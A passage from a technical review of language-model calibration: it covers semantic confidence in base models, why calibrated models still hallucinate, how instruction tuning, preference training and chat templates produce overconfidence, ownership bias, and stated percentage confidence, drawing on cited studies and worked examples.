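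They also conjecture that these corrections are easy to learn when the model can predict its own answer. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely as its final answer, it may have to change the probability of its very first token. To do this correctly, it needs to estimate, before writing anything, how likely it is to answer "Paris". It doesn't need to determine whether Paris is right. They prove that a small addition to the network could make the correction if the network already computed this estimate at every point in the reply. The proof shows that the correction is easy to represent, but not that the model would learn it in training.

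The theory makes three predictions. Base models should be semantically calibrated when they answer directly. They may lose this calibration when they reason step by step, because they often can't predict beforehand which answer the reasoning will reach. Calibration may also fail after reinforcement learning or DPO, because these methods don't train the model to minimize log loss on reference text.

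The argument also depends on the test questions resembling the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues give TruthfulQA as an example of a set where calibration could fail, because people often repeat the misconceptions it covers. Yet the largest model Kadavath and colleagues tested was well calibrated on it when the prompt listed the answer options. This result doesn't directly contradict the theory, under which calibration on such a set is possible but not guaranteed. Choosing a letter is also an easier task than writing an answer.

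### Probable text and true statements

A token likelihood, even a perfectly calibrated one, measures how likely a token is to come next, not how likely a statement is to be true. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) notes that a language model spreads probability over a vocabulary, whereas a statement is either valid or invalid. If people write a misquotation more often than the correct version, a model that predicts text well will give the misquotation the higher likelihood.

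*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday because of its good reviews. "Sandwich" and "salad" are good suggestions for a phone keyboard to make after "tuna". But if a model makes up whole sentences of this kind, nearly all of them will be false, however well it predicts each word.

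A model can also be calibrated about tokens and know very little. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of trigram models from the 1980s, which predicted each word from only the two before it. Such a model must make the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in "out of". If the two sentences are equally common, it gives "her mind" and "his mind" a 50% probability each. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but the model picks the wrong pronoun half the time.

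### Wording and meaning

Suppose a base model has four possible replies to a question about the capital of France.

| Reply | Probability | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.35 | Paris |
| "It's Paris" | 0.25 | Paris |
| "The capital is Paris" | 0.20 | Paris |
| "Lyon" | 0.20 | Lyon |

The most likely reply has a probability of 0.35, while the most likely meaning has a probability of 0.80. If the model answers 80% of such questions correctly, its semantic confidence is calibrated, but the likelihood of its best reply makes it look underconfident by 45 percentage points. The difference arises only because the model can say the same thing in several ways. If a prompt with one-word examples moved all the probability of the longer replies to "Paris", the likelihood of that reply would rise to 0.80, even though the model had learned nothing new about France.

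Splitting an answer's probability among several wordings can also change which answer ranks first. If the three Paris replies had probabilities of 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15 and "Lyon" had 0.40, "Lyon" would be the most likely reply even though Paris had a total probability of 0.60. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*, using the example of "computer" and "PC". In a multiple-choice test that scores the text of each option instead of its letter, a right answer can lose to a wrong one because part of its probability goes to synonyms that aren't among the options. They proposed adjusting each option's score for how likely its wording is in that type of text regardless of the question.

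*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the loss to synonyms as

Σ (probability of all wordings of the option − probability of the option as written)

summed over the options. If the options above are "Paris" and "Lyon", this is 0.45 for Paris and 0 for Lyon. The paper also shows when such losses can't matter for the choice: if the probability outside the options is smaller than the gap between the top two options, no redistribution could reverse their order. Here 0.45 lies outside the options and the gap is only 0.15, so "Lyon" would win if the other wordings had all meant Lyon. This safeguard applies only to the choice of answer. The confidence figure is wrong as soon as any probability goes to a synonym.

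### Length, openings and written reasoning

Much of what lowers the likelihood of a long reply is the choice of wording rather than the answer. For example, a model might begin with "The capital is" 25% of the time and then continue with "Paris" 80% of the time. "The capital is Paris" then has a probability of 0.20, though only the 80% concerns the answer.

The geometric mean, the common correction for length, can instead overstate confidence. Suppose a sentence has 20 tokens, of which 19 have a probability of 0.99 and one, the name that answers the question, has 0.50. The likelihood of the whole sentence is 0.41, but the geometric mean is 0.96 because it averages the uncertain name with 19 nearly certain tokens. Adding more such tokens would raise the mean further, even if the probability of the name stayed at 0.50.

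In multiple-choice tests, researchers often look only at the probability of each option letter as the first token. This works for a base model that continues an answer sheet, but a chat model may start with "Sure". Suppose the first token is "Sure" with probability 0.90, "B" with 0.06 and "C" with 0.04. Rescaling the letter probabilities to add up to 1 gives 60% for B, but this describes only the 10% of replies that begin with a letter. Nearly all the replies that begin with "Sure" might go on to choose C.

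This mismatch was large in some early chat models. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the answer letter with the highest first-token probability to the answer that six instruction-tuned models then wrote. On MMLU, with a prompt that asked for only a single letter, the two differed on 51.4% of questions for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.2% for the largest. The smallest model scored 41.0% by its written answers and 34.9% by its first tokens. The first-token choice could also change greatly with the prompt. On survey questions, the largest Llama 2 model's first-token choice was C about 85% of the time when the prompt included a sample question ending with "Answer: C", and 32% of the time when the prompt had no sample but told the model to start with a letter.

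In more recent models, the probability of a solution's first token can be a poor guide to whether the solution is right. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct begin its solutions to school mathematics problems with tokens it ranked from 1st to 20th. The top-ranked token had an average probability of 0.653, roughly 50,000 times that of the 20th (about 0.000013), but accuracy was 87.7% after the top-ranked token and 85.4% after the 20th. The likelihood of a full solution includes the probability of its first token, so two equally good solutions can differ in likelihood by a factor of thousands because one starts with an unusual word. The effect seems weaker in base models. In the base version of Gemma 4 31B, probability was spread over more openings and accuracy fell for the less likely ones, whereas the instruction-tuned version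 put nearly all its probability on one opening and was about equally accurate after any of them.

Written reasoning creates the opposite problem. Suppose a model works through a problem in writing, and 60% of its attempts lead to 12 and 40% to 15. By the end of each attempt, the text has already settled the answer, so the final number gets a likelihood of 0.99 whichever it is. Its probability given only the question comes from averaging over all the attempts:

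probability of 12 = 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598

If the model is right on 60% of such questions, its semantic confidence is calibrated, but the likelihood at the end of a single attempt is 39 percentage points too high. The 0.99 is still a good prediction of text, because a writer who has just derived 15, rightly or wrongly, almost always goes on to write 15. It measures whether the answer follows from the preceding reasoning, regardless of whether that reasoning is sound. This may partly explain why Kim and Kang found such different likelihoods for the same answers after different prompts.

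### Semantic calibration in over 650 evaluations

Nakkiran and colleagues tested their predictions in more than 650 evaluations of open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from families including Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama. They used two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school-level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly harder), and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Five solved examples in each prompt showed the model whether to reply with a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, step-by-step reasoning. The researchers estimated semantic confidence from 50 replies to each question and took the most common meaning as the model's answer.

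| Model and style of reply | Does the theory predict calibration? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base, word or phrase | Yes | Nearly always well calibrated |
| Base, full sentence | Yes | Nearly always well calibrated |
| Base, step-by-step | No | Underconfident on mathematics |
| Instruction-tuned, word or sentence | No | Mostly overconfident |
| Instruction-tuned, step-by-step | No | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

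Base models that answered directly were well calibrated at all sizes, including those with fewer than a billion parameters. They were also calibrated on SimpleQA, which consists of questions chosen to be hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Choosing questions this way can make models look overconfident, as with Humanity's Last Exam, but the base models' confidence matched their low accuracy.

The absence of a size effect differs from the result of Kadavath and colleagues, whose larger models were better calibrated, but the two studies measured different things. Kadavath and colleagues used lettered questions, which require a model to connect each letter with its option, and small models may do this badly. A model tested for semantic confidence only has to answer in its own words.

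The result for full sentences is important for the theory because training on individual tokens had produced calibrated confidence in the meaning of a sentence, which is not part of the loss. The five examples varied in sentence structure to encourage the models to vary their wording too. The probability of any single sentence would then be low, but the probability of the meaning was still calibrated.

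Base models were calibrated on a set of mathematics problems when they answered at once, but underconfident on the same problems when they reasoned step by step. This is because the study grades the most common answer across repeated attempts and treats that answer's share of the attempts as the model's confidence. Suppose 30 of 50 attempts at a problem reach the right answer and the other 20 make different mistakes. The most common answer is right, but its share is only 60%. If most problems are like this, accuracy is close to 100% and the model is underconfident by about 40 points. For someone who reads only one of the 50 replies, however, a confidence of 60% is about right, because that reply has a 60% chance of being correct.

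To test the proposed mechanism more directly, the researchers trained a small add-on to each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of the model's own answers to GSM8K problems. The models were better calibrated in the reply styles for which this was easy to learn. Most of the hard cases involved step-by-step reasoning, so the correlation largely reflects the same contrast between reasoning and direct answers. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, provides some evidence beyond that contrast, because it was also poorly calibrated when it answered in full sentences, and the add-on had trouble predicting its answers there too.

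When the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, they were usually overconfident. Bigger or more accurate models were not clearly less overconfident, except that a model with fewer errors has less room to be overconfident. But these models differ from their base versions in many ways, so a cleaner comparison uses three models from one lineage: the base model Mistral-7B, a version trained with SFT, and a version trained with SFT and then DPO. In full-sentence replies, the base and SFT versions were fairly well calibrated, and only the DPO version was badly calibrated.

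This matches the theory, since the first two models were trained on log loss and the third was then trained on a different objective. However, the evidence comes from a single lineage of fairly small models. DPO also changed the training data as well as the loss, so the comparison shows at which stage calibration broke down but not why. The results cover only semantic confidence, so they don't show whether a base model would be calibrated if asked to state a percentage.

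### Why calibrated models still produce falsehoods

Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated base model must make some false statements about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays or what someone had for lunch, which nobody can work out from other facts. Their proof assumes that the training text contains no errors. It also uses its own definition of calibration, under which statements that the model gives a certain probability should, on average, appear at that rate in real text.

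The argument starts from an estimate associated with Alan Turing. Suppose ten documents each give one person's birthday, and three of them are about people who appear in no other document. The estimate is that about 30% of further documents would give the birthday of someone new. A model that matches real text must therefore give about 30% of its probability to birthdays absent from the ten documents. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and far more of the possible ones are false, so nearly all of that 30% goes to false birthdays.

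The proven bound has the form

share of falsehoods ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small terms

One of the small terms shrinks as the number of documents grows. The other depends on the number of possible falsehoods per fact. For birthdays, which have 364 wrong dates for every right one, the 2023 version of this term is 300/364, or 0.82, which is too large for the bound to be informative. Statements about who ate what, where and why have vastly more possible falsehoods, so the term is negligible. If half of such statements appear only once in the training text, a calibrated model should make up about half of the statements of this kind that it produces.

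*Why Language Models Hallucinate* strengthened the result in 2025. Its version covers replies to questions, allows "I don't know" as an answer, and, for birthdays, replaces the troublesome term with 2/364. If 20% of a billion training examples are birthdays that appear only once, a calibrated base model answers wrongly at least about 19% of the time.

The paper also explains why miscalibration in this sense should be small after training on log loss, with an argument much like the one about turning 70% into 60%. If every statement probability above a certain threshold is multiplied by the same factor, the miscalibration in the bound equals the slope of the log loss with respect to that factor. So if the miscalibration isn't close to zero, rescaling those probabilities would lower the loss. This property is weaker than a low ECE because it concerns only one threshold.

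The bound doesn't apply to every kind of error a model makes. It excludes facts that appear many times in the training text, such as Einstein's birthday, and facts that follow rules, such as sums. Kalai and Vempala note that most published articles probably appear more than once, so their theorem doesn't explain why models invent references. A program could avoid ever being wrong by answering only what it can look up in a database or compute with a calculator, and replying "I don't know" to everything else. But it would predict ordinary text very poorly, so it would be miscalibrated in the sense of the theorem.

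These falsehoods don't require overconfidence. A model that knows nothing about a person's birthday can give each of 365 dates a probability of about 0.3%. Whichever date it writes will almost certainly be wrong, but its semantic confidence and its accuracy are both about 0.3%. A reader can't tell from the date alone how low its probability was. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports that the chat model DeepSeek-V3, asked three times for one author's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different dates, all wrong. Each reply looked like a statement of fact, and only the disagreement between them showed that the model was guessing.

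## Instruction tuning, human preferences and the chat format

Post-training is the best-known candidate cause of overconfidence in chat models. Base models are often well calibrated when they answer directly, but the chat models built from them usually are not. Post-training usually combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training with a move to a chat format, in which the user and the model take separate turns. Any of these steps could raise confidence more than accuracy.

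### GPT-4 before and after post-training

OpenAI drew attention to the problem in 2023 with two reliability diagrams in its technical report on GPT-4. Both plotted the model's accuracy on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, against its confidence, measured as the probabilities it gave the letters A to D. The base model was almost perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.007. After post-training, the ECE was 0.074, about ten times as high.

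The diagrams show that the finished model was worse calibrated than the base model on these questions, but they don't show why. OpenAI compared only the versions before and after all of post-training, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of example conversations, RLHF and the chat format. It also covers only one model, one type of question and one measure of confidence. Post-training did make GPT-4 much more accurate on TruthfulQA.

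Developers have rarely published such comparisons since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Most of the later evidence therefore comes from open models whose developers release both a base version and a tuned one.

### Six models with and without the chat template

A chat model normally receives its input in a chat template, which uses fixed markers to show where each turn begins and ends. Earlier studies had tested tuned models only in this format, so their results could have come from the training or from the template. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated the two by testing six models on MMLU questions. They gave the questions to the base version of each model as plain text,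 and to the tuned version both as the same plain text and in its template. In every case the last word before the model's reply was "Answer:", which made the next token likely to be a letter rather than an opening such as "Sure".

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, no template | ECE, tuned, with template | Wrong answers, with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 30.9% |
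| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 20.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 27.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 16.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 41.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 25.5% |

On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1 points. The template added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of ECE. Training therefore accounted for about five-sixths of the total increase in ECE, but the split varied by model family. The template made almost no difference in Qwen3 4B but contributed about as much as training did in the two Llama models. The template condition also changed the wording of the instruction slightly, so its small average effect may not come from the markers alone.

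"Tuned" here refers to all training after the base model. Qwen3, for example, also went through reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that the weights matter more than the layout of the prompt, but it doesn't separate the effects of different kinds of training.

The paper describes its ECE as covering the probabilities of all four options, not only the one the model chose. This makes a large difference. Suppose a model is always certain and gets 40% of questions wrong. Counting only its chosen answers, its ECE is 0.40. If the rejected options count too, a quarter of all the probabilities are 100% figures that are too high by 40 points, and the other three-quarters are 0% figures that are too low by 13.3 points, since one of the three rejected options is right 40% of the time. ECE is then

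¼ × 0.40 + ¾ × 0.133 = 0.20

The published figures for this first experiment fit the narrower definition better. The paper reports an ECE of 0.421 for Gemma 3 4B. If the model had been certain of every answer in its template, its ECE would have been 0.419 over chosen answers and 0.209 over all options. If the paper did use the narrower definition, both tuned Gemma models gave nearly 100% confidence to almost all their answers.

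In the paper's other experiments, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each of the four options in turn as the answer and asked the model how likely it was to be right. They measured this as P(True), as a percentage, and as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", spaced evenly between 0 and 1. The base version had a lower ECE than the tuned one in all six pairs and on all three measures, with or without the template. For P(True), the average ECE was 0.10 for base models, 0.27 after tuning and 0.29 with the template, although the template lowered ECE in three of the six models. For percentages, the averages were 0.39, 0.55 and 0.61. These values are high because only one option in four is right, so a model that gives 100% to every option has an ECE of 0.75.

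### Ownership bias

The template also matters because it marks which text is the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answers to the same questions either in the model's turn or in the user's message. All six models assigned an answer higher confidence, on average, when it appeared in their own turn, a pattern the paper calls ownership bias.

| Measure | Extra confidence in the model's own turn | Extra ECE |
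|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 9.8 points |
| Percentage | 18.1 points | 17.9 points |
| Phrase | 26.8 points | 26.1 points |

The extra confidence went to both right and wrong answers. Some wrong options received almost no confidence in the user's message but up to 60% in the model's turn. Confidence across a question's four options should total 100%. The totals averaged 198% to 315% when the model appeared to have supplied the answer and 135% to 243% when the user supplied it, so changing the speaker removes only part of the error.

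Sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with their users, would have produced the opposite result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats an answer in its own turn as one it must have had a reason to give. In an ordinary conversation that inference would be sensible but redundant, since the model can judge the answer directly. Here it was wrong, because the researchers had written all four options into the model's turn and three were false.

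The bias varies a lot in size. When models stated a percentage, it was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35.4 points for Qwen3 30B. It also appeared on questions without listed options. Averaged over the six models, it was between 7 and 20 points on school mathematics, TruthfulQA and an open-ended version of MMLU, depending on the measure. On the original MMLU, the bias of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was 7.6 points for P(True), 11.2 for percentages and 22.2 for phrases.

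Users can easily correct for this by copying the model's answer into a new message and asking how likely it is to be right. On the multiple-choice questions, the benefit is partly an artefact, because when three-quarters of the answers are wrong, anything that lowers confidence in all of them reduces ECE. But ECE also fell by 8 to 14 points on school mathematics, where the test has no list of wrong options. The bias may also have affected the HaluEval results of Michael and colleagues, where the prompt told models that the answers were their own and the models accepted too many false ones.

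### Why preference training sharpens probabilities

Ownership bias describes how tuned models judge an answer that is already written. Tuning also concentrates the probabilities of the answers themselves, which ownership bias doesn't explain. For preference training, part of the explanation is mathematical.

RLHF adjusts a model to earn a high reward without moving too far from the model it started as. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, write the standard objective as

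average reward − β × KL(new model, starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(new probability / starting probability) over replies from the new model. It is zero when the two models are identical. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes change. For a given question, the best possible new probabilities are

new probability of a reply = starting probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

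where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for the reward and put the result into the objective, which becomes β × ln Z − β × KL(new model, best model). The first part is fixed and KL is never negative, so the objective is highest when the new model equals the best one.

Suppose a model gives 60% to one answer and 40% to another, and 60% of people prefer the first. The usual reward model assumes that

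share of people who prefer the first = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

so the rewards must differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or ln 1.5. The starting odds are also 1.5 to 1. After training, the odds are 1.5 × 1.5^(1/β).

| β | Odds of the first answer | Probability of the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 86 | 0.99 |

The model becomes far more certain even though the reward only reproduces a split it already had. The calculation multiplies the reward into the starting odds as if it were new evidence, so the same 60/40 split is counted twice at β = 1 and eleven times at β = 0.1. If 60% of such answers are right, the model was calibrated before training and, at β = 0.1, is overconfident by 39 points afterwards.

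Xiao, Li and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which training with no penalty for change turns a 51/49 split among people into 100/0 in the model. The flaw is in the objective, so a perfect reward model wouldn't remove it. Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over more replies. The best model under this new objective has probabilities proportional to exp(reward), which gives exactly 60/40 in the example. In tests, the remedy only partly corrected the problem, reducing the distance between the model's preferences and the reward model's by 29% for Llama 2 7B and 41% for OPT 1.3B.

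DPO has the same problem. It applies log loss to the model's implied prediction of which of two replies people preferred. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, point out that this encourages accurate probabilities for the preference, not for the reply. If people split 60/40 on a pair, the loss is lowest when training has multiplied the odds between the two replies by 1.5^(1/β), as in RLHF. If each pair has only one verdict, the model can always lower its training loss by further raising the odds of the preferred reply over the other. Similarly, once the image classifiers of 2017 had labelled all their training images correctly, they could always lower their training loss by becoming more confident.

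Sharpening doesn't always cause overconfidence. If people reliably prefer true answers, their judgments contain information that the starting model lacked, and some of the added confidence is justified. Real training also stops before it reaches the best possible model. But rewards can be biased as well as redundant. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* found that reward models tend to favour replies that express high confidence.

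### Preference collapse on exam questions

In preference training, people compare whole replies rather than the letters A to D, so the formula alone doesn't predict overconfidence on a multiple-choice test. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, argue that a model that has learned to put nearly all its probability on one of two replies does the same with four answer options. This is plausible, but their experiments don't test it separately.

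Xiao, Hou and colleagues examined four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. DPO was the last stage of training for three of them, and the paper lists the fourth, Vicuna, as an RLHF model. All four were overconfident on a mixture of MMLU, medical and elementary science questions. The researchers then trained each model for five passes on 3,000 such questions, using log loss on the letter of the right answer. They tested the trained models on 2,000 other questions from the same sources and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that the models had not trained on.

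| Model | ECE, same sources: before | After | ECE, ARC-Challenge: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu version) | 0.195 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.033 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.042 |

Accuracy on the first set rose by only 1 to 4 points, so most of the improvement came from lower confidence. The models stayed about as good at producing or recognising the replies that people prefer, so the benefits of preference training did not require sharp probabilities on exam questions.

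Xiao, Hou and colleagues selected the four models because they were poorly calibrated, and left out Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 8B because its calibration was decent. The experiments therefore show that overconfidence in such models can be repaired, but not that preference training always produces it.

The paper also offers a theory in which a model can be perfectly calibrated only below a certain accuracy, defined as the accuracy of the best perfectly calibrated model. But a model can reach an ECE of zero at any accuracy by reporting that accuracy as its confidence in every chosen answer, so the threshold can only describe what a particular training method can achieve. In practice, there was a trade-off between accuracy and calibration. When the researchers also trained on the text of the questions, one model reached 90% accuracy but was poorly calibrated.

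### The dispute over supervised fine-tuning

The repair in that study was a form of supervised fine-tuning, which other researchers blame for overconfidence. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the base model LLaMA 7B on two sets of instructions with example replies: Alpaca, which an OpenAI model had generated from 175 tasks written by people, and a set from volunteers on the OpenAssistant project. They measured token likelihoods on ordinary text, on names in Wikipedia sentences and on MMLU, and found that fine-tuning generally worsened calibration on all three. Alpaca worsened calibration more than the OpenAssistant data did, even with samples of equal size.

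RLHF did little further harm in that study, which seems to contradict the account of preference collapse, but the test was mild. Zhu and colleagues started from a model already made overconfident by three passes through Alpaca, and they took their preferences from GPT-4 instead of people. They also used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. LoRA had also limited the damage from supervised fine-tuning.

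Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, also isolated the effect of SFT by starting from base models and using no preference training. They tuned three models on general instruction data and tested them on GlobalMMLU, a translation of MMLU into 42 languages, and MMLU-ProX, a harder version in 29 languages. The ranges in the table cover two sets of training data.

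| Model | GlobalMMLU: base ECE | After SFT | MMLU-ProX: base ECE | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.051 | 0.185–0.317 | 0.040 | 0.100–0.171 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.041 | 0.053–0.066 | 0.150 | 0.129–0.132 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.023 | 0.071–0.073 | 0.143 | 0.159–0.163 |

Confidence rose even in languages absent from the training data, such as Yoruba, where accuracy did not change. But calibration worsened severely only in the smallest model. In the two larger ones, ECE rose by 1 to 5 points on GlobalMMLU, and Mistral's calibration improved slightly on MMLU-ProX. Per-token label smoothing brought Gemma's ECE on GlobalMMLU back to about 0.04, so training that pushes a model towards complete certainty on each token seems to be part of the cause.

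Other studies find that SFT improves calibration. Xie and colleagues trained an already post-trained version of Qwen3 4B on seven question sets, including trivia, news classification and school mathematics. SFT cut its average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034, while DPO on the same data left it at 0.117. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports that SFT reduced ECE to about 7% on a common-sense question set and 4% on a content-moderation task. In the Mistral lineage that Nakkiran and colleagues tested, calibration broke down only after DPO.

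Differences in training data explain much of this disagreement. In the studies where SFT clearly helped, researchers trained models on correct answers to the same kinds of question that they later tested. Log loss on a single answer letter is a proper loss for the probability that the letter is right, so this kind of SFT is close to training calibration directly. Xie and colleagues also included examples in which the model judged whether its own answer was correct. In the studies where researchers attributed overconfidence to SFT, they trained models on general instructions and replies. Log loss on this data trains a model to predict what the writer of a reply would say next, but doesn't ensure that its probabilities remain accurate on exam questions, which look quite different.

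The models also differed in calibration before SFT. Huang and colleagues began with base models whose ECE on GlobalMMLU was between 0.02 and 0.05, which left little room for improvement. Xie and colleagues and Xiao, Hou and colleagues began with tuned models whose ECE averaged 0.14 to 0.20. After SFT, the models with at least 4 billion parameters had ECEs of about 0.02 to 0.07 on GlobalMMLU, the seven tasks of Xie and colleagues and the mixed exam questions. SFT can therefore seem to harm the calibration of a base model and improve that of a preference-trained model, even if both end up similarly calibrated. The tests are too different to establish this firmly, and the high ECEs on MMLU-ProX don't fit the pattern. A direct test would train one base model on conversations and a copy of it on exam questions, with the same number of passes through each.

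Repetition has a clearer effect within a single study. Zhu and colleagues found that one pass through the OpenAssistant data made LLaMA better calibrated on MMLU, possibly because it had learned to follow the question format, but calibration deteriorated quickly in later passes. By contrast, longer initial training on a vast and varied body of text had mostly improved calibration. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that results could change sharply from one pass to the next, and that the best measure of confidence could depend on the number of passes. But repetition alone doesn't explain the disagreement, because Xiao, Hou and colleagues improved calibration with five passes through only 3,000 questions. They used a form of LoRA and a low learning rate, which may have kept the model from fitting those questions too closely.

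Both sides of the dispute over SFT relied largely on token likelihoods, so the measure of confidence doesn't explain it either. People disagree about instruction tuning as a whole because they measure confidence differently. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared the base and tuned versions of three models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Tuning raised the ECE of token likelihoods in all nine comparisons, but lowered the ECE of stated confidence in six of them.

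Tuning can lower the ECE of stated confidence while turning underconfidence into overconfidence. On easy science questions, both the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B were right 82% of the time. The base version stated an average confidence of 49% and the tuned version 90%, so the model went from 33 points underconfident to 8 points overconfident. Qwen2.5 7B was still underconfident after tuning on common-sense questions, where it was right 83% of the time but stated 39% confidence.

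Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found instead that tuning worsened stated percentages in all six of their models, perhaps because they asked about every option, of which a quarter were right. Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the chosen answer, which was right 57% to 85% of the time. If tuning raises stated confidence in everything, it will usually increase the error across all options, but it can reduce the error on chosen answers when the base model's figures were too low.

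Even studies that use the same measure can get different results. For the tuned Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, Proskurina and colleagues report an ECE of 0.059 for token likelihoods, while the other study reports 0.118 without the chat template and 0.167 with it. Accuracy was between 68% and 70% in all three cases, so the difference in ECE must come from how the researchers posed the questions and extracted the probabilities.

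## Confidence stated in words and percentages

When a chat model writes "I'm 90% sure", the 90 is generated text like the rest of the reply. An image classifier's confidence is the probability it computes to choose a label, and log loss trains that probability directly. A language model usually states its confidence after answering, and next-token training teaches it only which figure a writer would be likely to give. Suppose that in a certain kind of text, writers claim 90% confidence in seven cases out of ten and 50% in the other three. A model that has learned this pattern perfectly gives "90" a probability of 0.7, even if its own answers are right only half the time.

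The percentages that a language model writes can also be impossible as probabilities. A classifier with four labels always gives its top label at least 25%, because the four probabilities add up to 100%. Terranova and colleagues tested 23 open models in seven languages and found that models sometimes expressed less than 25% confidence in the answer they had just chosen from four options.

### Teaching a model to state percentages

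Models can be trained to state percentages that reflect their accuracy. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) showed this with GPT-3 in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*. They wrote 21 kinds of arithmetic task, divided them into narrower types (by number of digits, for example), and measured how often GPT-3 got each type right. Each training example contained a question, GPT-3's own answer and its accuracy on that type of question. If GPT-3 solved 30% of three-digit subtractions, every three-digit subtraction was labelled 30%.

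After fine-tuning on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, the model stated its confidence as a percentage on two new groups of questions. Questions in one group had several right answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208", and those in the other involved multiplication and division. The ECE figures use bins with equal numbers of answers.

| Source of the confidence | Several right answers: Brier | ECE | Multiplication and division: Brier | ECE |
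|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage, after training | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Token likelihood of the answer | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| P(True), after training | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| The same figure every time | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

Stated percentages did best on the questions with several right answers, although they were too low. GPT-3 typically got 65% of these questions right, compared with 21% of the training questions, and its confidence rose less than its accuracy. On multiplication and division, stated percentages had the highest ECE of the four methods and a slightly worse Brier score than assigning the same confidence to every question.

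Lin and colleagues also tried five verbal labels instead of percentages. Meaningless names worked slightly better than words such as "lowest" and "highest", so GPT-3 learned the link between label and accuracy from fine-tuning and relied little on the words' ordinary meaning. Fifty examples in the prompt worked almost as well as fine-tuning, which suggests that GPT-3 could already distinguish easy sums from hard ones and mainly had to learn to express the difference.

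### Better than sampling, but still overconfident

In 2023 two groups asked chat models to state their confidence without training them to do so, and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the models' own probabilities. Token probabilities were unavailable for most of the models, so the researchers compared stated confidence with semantic confidence, estimated from ten sampled answers to each question.

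The table gives the ECE for two of their five models. For the last column, each model listed four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers used the most probable guess.

| Model and questions | Semantic confidence | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, trivia | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.054 |
| GPT-3.5, science | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-3.5, TruthfulQA | 0.451 | 0.389 | 0.203 |
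| GPT-4, trivia | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4, science | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

Across all five models and three question sets, stated confidence in a single guess had the lower ECE in 12 of 15 comparisons.

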